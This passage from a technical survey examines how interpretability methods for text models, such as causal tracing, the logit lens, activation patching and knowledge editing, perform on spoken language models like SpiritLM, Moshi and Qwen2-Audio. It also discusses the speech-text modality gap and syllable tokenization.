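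The steering also changed questions more than statements. The edit with average states cut the share of CSM's questions with rising pitch from 93% to 38%, but raised the share for statements only from 17% to 39%. Pushing questions towards statements damaged the voice. Vectors from recordings of people imitating the melodies worked better, moving between 56% and 72% of recordings to the other melody with little loss of naturalness.

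The 2026 experiments on how token models process incoming speech concern other properties. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies causal tracing to factual recall in SpiritLM. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* steers the activations of PersonaPlex, which receives the user's speech as codec tokens. When a user interrupts it, PersonaPlex takes about 0.6 seconds to switch from predicting its own speech to predicting the user's, and it often misses the first word. No one has yet tested whether the internal transcription that Sternberg and colleagues found affects a model's answers.

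The test used interruptions such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", where the answer depends on the first word. Adding the difference between the model's listening and speaking states at the start of the interruption raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 45%, and the share of replies that mentioned the first word or a synonym from 40% to 72%. This edit changes how well the model takes in whatever the user says next, so the test can't show whether the model relies on the sound, identity or meaning of "submarine".

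## Which interpretability methods for text models work on speech?

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, shows which parts of a text model matter when it recalls a fact. When Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied it to spoken prompts in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, most of the pattern they had found with written prompts disappeared. The model may recall facts differently when the prompt is spoken, or the method may depend on properties of text that speech lacks.

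### One word, a dozen tokens

SpiritLM is a version of the text model Llama 2 trained further on text, speech and sequences that interleave the two. Each of its speech tokens covers 40 milliseconds, according to *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal*. In the written prompt "The capital of Italy is", the word "Italy" is normally a single token. If a speaker takes 480 milliseconds to say it, the word becomes 12 speech tokens in SpiritLM, 24 in GSLM, and 48 in Moshi, which packs them into six positions.

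Interpretability methods for text models usually assume that a person can read a token. A researcher who finds that a feature is active on "Italy" can start guessing what the feature means. A speech token is a number, such as 417, and hearing the 40 milliseconds of sound it represents helps little. This is one reason features in speech models are so hard to name.

Text methods also rely on a word having an obvious position. In text, a researcher can probe or patch the state at "Italy", or at the last piece of a longer name. When a spoken word spans 12 positions, the researcher has to choose one, average them all or test each one. Averaging loses their order, and testing each one makes it more likely that a lens will show the word by chance. The number of positions also varies. *Spirit LM* (2024) describes a vocabulary of 501 speech tokens and a step that merges repeats, so a drawn-out "Italy"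 may have no more tokens than a hurried one.

SpiritLM uses one token per position, while each of Moshi's positions combines tokens from both speakers, so a hidden state in Moshi may reflect either speaker's words or both. Moshi poses a further problem for the logit lens because it turns hidden states into audio tokens with a smaller Transformer instead of a single output layer.

Finally, it is easier to change a single word in text than in speech. Replacing "Italy" with "Spain" in text leaves every other token unchanged and in place. If the sentence is recorded again with "Spain", the word is shorter, so the tokens after it move, and the speaker's pitch and timing also vary. Even splicing "Spain" into the old recording can change the tokens for "capital", because HuBERT computes each vector from the whole utterance.

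### Tracing a fact through SpiritLM

Causal tracing avoids replacing the word by adding noise to it. The method, which Meng and colleagues developed for text models in 2022, compares three runs. In an example with invented numbers:

| Run | What the model receives | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "The capital of Italy is" | 0.50 |
| Corrupted | The same prompt, with noise added to the vectors for "Italy" | 0.01 |
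| Restored | The noisy prompt, with one hidden state copied from the clean run | 0.21 |

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}},$$

which is 0.20 here. Researchers repeat the third run for every position and layer, then average over many prompts. They can also restore only the output of a layer's attention, which moves information between positions, or of its feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

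Modica and colleagues used a collection of almost 1,000 factual prompts that the older text model GPT-2 XL can complete, and converted them to speech with the synthesiser MeloTTS. SpiritLM answered in text whether the prompt was written or spoken, so only the form of the input differed.

With written prompts, SpiritLM gave nearly the same result as the original Llama 2. Restoring states had a strong effect at the subject ("Italy"), especially in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, and at the last position in the upper layers. Training on speech had therefore left the text mechanism largely intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and spread over more layers and positions, though restoring attention or feed-forward states around the subject still had some effect.

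Modica and colleagues conclude that the recall mechanisms carry over only partially from text to speech. They can't tell whether the cause is the model, noise from the experimental conditions or the mapping between speech and text tokens.

### Why was the spoken trace so weak?

Modica and colleagues restored one speech token at a time, which could explain much of the difference. The corrupted run adds noise to every token of the subject, so restoring one of the 12 tokens in "Italy" leaves the other 11 noisy. They aggregated the traces by text token only afterwards. If each token contributed equally to the 0.49 that the noise removed, restoring one would return about 0.04, while restoring all of them at the input would return the whole 0.49. If the model needs most of the word to recognise it, restoring a single token might return nothing.

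This problem should be worst in the early layers. In later layers, one position may represent the whole word, as Sternberg and colleagues' logit-lens results suggest. Restoring that position could recover much of the answer, but averaging its effect with those of the other positions would hide this. Modica and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged the traces, added them or took the largest.

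With spoken prompts, there was also much less probability of the right answer to restore. In the thesis behind the paper, *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, Modica and Landin (2025) found that SpiritLM completed 73.9% of the written prompts correctly but only 11.0% of the spoken ones. The average probability of the right answer was 37.8% for text and 1.8% for speech. Restoring a hidden state normally can't recover more probability than the noise removed, so the indirect effect on an average spoken prompt could hardly exceed 1.8 percentage points.

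The paper separates out the spoken prompts that SpiritLM gets right, which should raise that limit. But the main results figure gives 754 prompts for both speech and text. With an 11% success rate, SpiritLM would have answered little more than a hundred spoken prompts correctly. Either most of the speech traces come from prompts that the model got wrong, or the 754 applies only to text.

Dividing by the total effect of the noise would make the two conditions easier to compare:

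$$\text{share restored} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In the example above, the share is 0.20/0.49, or 41%. Suppose a spoken prompt has probabilities of 0.020, 0.002 and 0.009 in the three runs. Its indirect effect is 0.007, about a thirtieth as large, but its share is 39%.

The speech recogniser Whisper-small transcribed the synthesised prompts with a word error rate of 19%. If errors were independent, only 35% of five-word prompts would be transcribed without a mistake. Errors in names are especially harmful because the name is usually the subject, and Modica and colleagues point out that proper nouns are hard to transcribe. But these figures overstate the problem with the recordings, because SpiritLM doesn't necessarily make the same errors as Whisper, and many of Whisper's errors may be only misspellings. Using only the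 prompts that SpiritLM answers correctly from speech would remove most of the remaining problem.

The paper may also locate the subject incorrectly. Its formula multiplies each word's start and end times, taken from a forced aligner, by a fixed token rate. At 25 tokens a second, it places "Italy", spoken from 0.80 to 1.28 seconds, at tokens 20 to 32. But the formula doesn't account for merging repeated tokens. If merging removed a quarter of the tokens, the word would run from about 15 to 24, and the noise would miss its first half and hit "is". The team checked the time boundaries by hand, but this wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake.

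The experiment therefore shows that SpiritLM recalls facts poorly from speech, but it doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism when it succeeds. A better test would use prompts that the model answers correctly in both speech and text, restore all of a word's tokens together, and report the share restored. It could also include written prompts with the subject spelled out letter by letter. If "I-t-a-l-y" also gave a weak trace, the number of tokens in the word would be a likely cause.

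### The same method on Qwen2-Audio

Causal tracing gave a clearer pattern in a continuous-input model. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced facts in Qwen2-Audio, using only prompts that the model answered correctly from speech (250 from one collection and 100 from another). They used a forced aligner to find the audio frames where the subject of each fact was spoken, then added noise to those frames at the start of the audio encoder.

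On the smaller collection, the strongest audio-side effects came from encoder layers 25 to 31, at the first word of the subject. The last word of the prompt mattered more in the later layers of the language model. Chung and colleagues also describe restoring one frame at a time, though across a window of nine layers. Restoring single frames can therefore give a clear result, at least with a wide window of layers and prompts that the model can answer.

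One causal tracing study concludes that the audio encoder and the language model jointly encode factual knowledge, but the tracing doesn't establish this for the encoder. The noise was added at the encoder's input, so restoring a clean state in one of its late layers gives the language model an intact representation of "Italy". The language model could then retrieve "Rome" by itself, even if the encoder encoded nothing about capitals.

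The study also adapted a method for editing facts. For text, the method takes the hidden state at a word as a key $k$ and changes a weight matrix $W$ by a small amount $\Delta$, so that the key leads to a new value:

$$(W + \Delta)k = v_{\text{new}}.$$

Chung and colleagues averaged the frames of a spoken word to get a single key. They edited one layer of the encoder and then one layer of the language model, and reset the weights after each fact. Before editing, the model preferred the new answer over the old one in 20.4% of cases. After editing, it did so in 95.2% of cases, and in 78.7% with rephrased prompts. But it kept the right answer on related facts 64.7% of the time, down from 76.2%.

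Averaging a word's frames is therefore enough to change an answer. But the changed answer doesn't show where the fact was stored, because an edit to the encoder may work by making the language model recognize "Italy" as something else.

### Speech that resembles text but leads to worse answers

Modica and colleagues suspect that SpiritLM recalls fewer facts from speech because its hidden states for speech and text point in similar directions but differ in magnitude. They take this idea partly from *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), in which Xiang, Zhao and colleagues trained eight continuous-input models from four text models. The new models scored about 25% lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on written ones. Roughly a third of the drop came from skills that the training had damaged, and the rest from using speech instead of text.

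Xiang and colleagues averaged each question's hidden states at every layer and compared the averages for the spoken and written versions. In deeper layers, the averages became more similar in direction, as measured by cosine similarity. But the straight-line distance between them also grew, which the researchers interpret as their magnitudes diverging.

A growing distance doesn't prove that the lengths differ. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° are a distance of 1 apart. If both grow to length 10 and the angle narrows to 20°, the distance rises to 3.5, although the vectors still have the same length and point in more similar directions. Measuring the lengths separately would show whether they differ.

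They then edited the speech vectors directly. For each text token, they found the most similar speech vector, and the matches mostly followed the order of the words even without a forced aligner. They gave the matched speech vectors either the direction or the length of the text vectors. They did this for either the three worst matches or all of them. The table shows accuracy on spoken questions in percent. LoRA is a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them.

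| Model | Text | Speech | Direction, worst three | Direction, all | Length, worst three | Length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights trained | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, all weights trained | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 40.0 |

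Correcting the direction helped in five of the eight cases, while correcting the length helped in only one. This is evidence that length is not the main problem. But the gains from correcting direction are hard to interpret, because the edit uses the text of the question and passes some of it to the model. A partial transcript should help a speech model whatever the usual cause of its errors.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, also found that similar internal representations of speech and text don't guarantee similar accuracy. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, spoken and written versions of a question had similar structure, measured with CKA. Yet on a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% of written questions correctly and 59.9% of spoken ones. On a task that involves working out who is telling the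 truth in a chain of statements, it scored 89.6% with text and 52.0% with speech.

The logit lens can be used to follow the margin between the right answer and its strongest competitor across layers. In layers 23 to 28, the margin was larger for text on the 233 questions that the model got right only from text, and larger for speech on the 107 that it got right only from speech. The grouping nearly guarantees this result, because the questions were grouped by which input gave the right answer. But the result does show that text and speech can lead to different answers after their hidden states have become similar.

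Attention was also more spread out over speech than over text. In those late layers, it took 3.74 times as many speech positions as text positions to account for 90% of the model's attention. If these are counts of positions, part of the difference is expected, because speech uses several positions per word. Concentrating attention on fewer speech positions made the model prefer one of two answer codes more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. Among spoken questions, the spread of attention didn't clearly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

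Shortening the input gave mixed results. The model had answered 233 of the 1,000 questions correctly from text but not from speech. Merging audio tokens corrected 99 of these but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points, so it must have made more than 100 correct answers wrong. Speeding up the recording by a fifth corrected 113 of the 233 and raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points.

*Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) found that Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio need fewer separate speech tokens in deeper layers. From layer 25 onward, keeping about 26% of the tokens was enough for normal transcription, while early layers needed far more. When tokens in the middle layers were reduced, the model sometimes wrote "spirit" for "ghost" and "veil" for "vesture". "Ghost" and "spirit" are close in meaning but not in sound, which hints that the model represents lexical meaning.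 However, a handful of examples can't show how common such substitutions are, and the model may have guessed some of them from the surrounding words.

Most attempts to close the gap between speech and text change how the model is trained. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reviews several that train a model's output for speech to match its output for text. Such training could also make interpretability methods for text models work better on speech, but the findings would apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

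### Perplexity and spoken answers

Researchers often judge a language model by how probable it finds a sequence. The usual score is the average surprise per token,

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$. For speech with several codebooks, the average usually treats every token in every codebook as equally important.

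Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, argue that averaging over all of a recording's tokens hides what the models detect. Their test pairs a consistent recording with one in which something suddenly changes, such as the speaker. A good model should assign the second a lower probability. The better models reacted to the change, but only briefly.

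Suppose a recording has 250 tokens and the change makes 12 of them more surprising by 1 unit each. The average surprise rises by 1 over those 12 tokens but by only 0.048 over the whole recording, which random differences elsewhere can easily outweigh. The paper therefore proposes scoring only the half second after the change. Another version of the score also subtracts how surprising the same tokens would be without the preceding speech.

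The new scores raised the correlation with human ratings of the models' own speech from 0.64 to 0.8. The best model closed 83% of the gap between models and people. These tests concern voices, sentiment and background sound, so they don't show that perplexity is equally misleading for words or grammar. The local score also requires researchers to know when the change occurs.

The same issue affects patching. Researchers usually measure its effect by the probability of one answer, which works when the answer is the written token "Rome". A spoken "Rome" might have 12 tokens, and a speaker can say it in many ways. If a model gives each token of one version a probability of 0.5, the whole version has a probability of only about 0.0002, even if the model always answers "Rome". Modica and colleagues avoided this by having SpiritLM answer in text. For spoken answers, researchers could transcribe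 many generated replies and count how often "Rome" occurs.

### Would syllable tokens help?

Longer tokens would reduce many of these problems. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* describes one way to make tokens that roughly match syllables. An algorithm compares all the vectors in a recording and divides the sequence into stretches of similar vectors. It then merges neighbouring stretches that are still very similar, averages the vectors in each stretch and clusters the averages. A recording of "It's cold in here" has 60 HuBERT vectors but might become four tokens, one per syllable.

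*findsylls* (2026), a toolkit with several methods for splitting speech into syllable-level tokens, reports 3.1 to 5.8 tokens per second, compared with 50 to 100 vectors per second in ordinary speech models. "Italy" would have about three tokens, which text methods can already handle. A lens that checks every position in 28 layers would then have 84 chances to find the word by accident, instead of 336 if the word took up twelve positions.

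Language models can learn from syllable tokens. *SyllableLM* (2024) reported faster training and better results than comparable systems. In *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), models with syllable tokens matched or beat models that used more tokens per second on tests of spoken language understanding, with a fifth of the computation. *ZeroSyl* (2026) did better than other syllable systems at recognising real words, judging grammar and choosing a sensible continuation of a story.

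But syllables are still units of sound, so the first syllable of "Italy" resembles the word "it", and nothing in the clustering puts "cold" near "chilly". Averaging over a syllable may also discard changes in pitch, as averaging over vowels did in Osakuade and King's test on Mandarin. Syllable tokens would make words easier to locate but could make tone of voice harder to study. No published study appears to have tried causal tracing on a model that uses them.

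### Method by method

Linear probes need the least adaptation because they require only vectors and labels. The tuned lens, which learns a separate transformation for each layer, may improve on the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes the tuned lens among its standard methods. Patching also works on speech if researchers match whole words instead of single tokens.

| Method | What it needs | What happens in speech | Workaround |
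|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One vector and one label per example | A word covers many vectors, its boundaries are uncertain, and its sound can stand in for its meaning | Forced alignment, pooling that keeps the order, and tests on new words and speakers |
| Logit lens | A single output layer with a readable vocabulary | It finds written words in some interleaved models, but may return only speech tokens in others, and long words get more chances | Latent or tuned lens, a linear probe for comparison, and control words of similar frequency |
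| Activation patching and causal tracing | Matching positions in two runs, and an answer with a clear probability | Words differ in length, one token holds only part of a word, and spoken answers have no single form | Patch the answer position or a whole word, use prompts the model gets right, and report the share restored |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states made of a few properties, and features that recur when training is repeated | Some features track sounds, voices or emotion, but many change between runs, and one property may be spread over hundreds | Several training runs, random features as a control, and a linear probe for comparison |
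| Automatic naming | Short examples that a person or model can understand | One token is too short to interpret, and a longer clip contains many other sounds | Aligned transcripts, measured pitch and loudness, and tests of each name on weaker activations |
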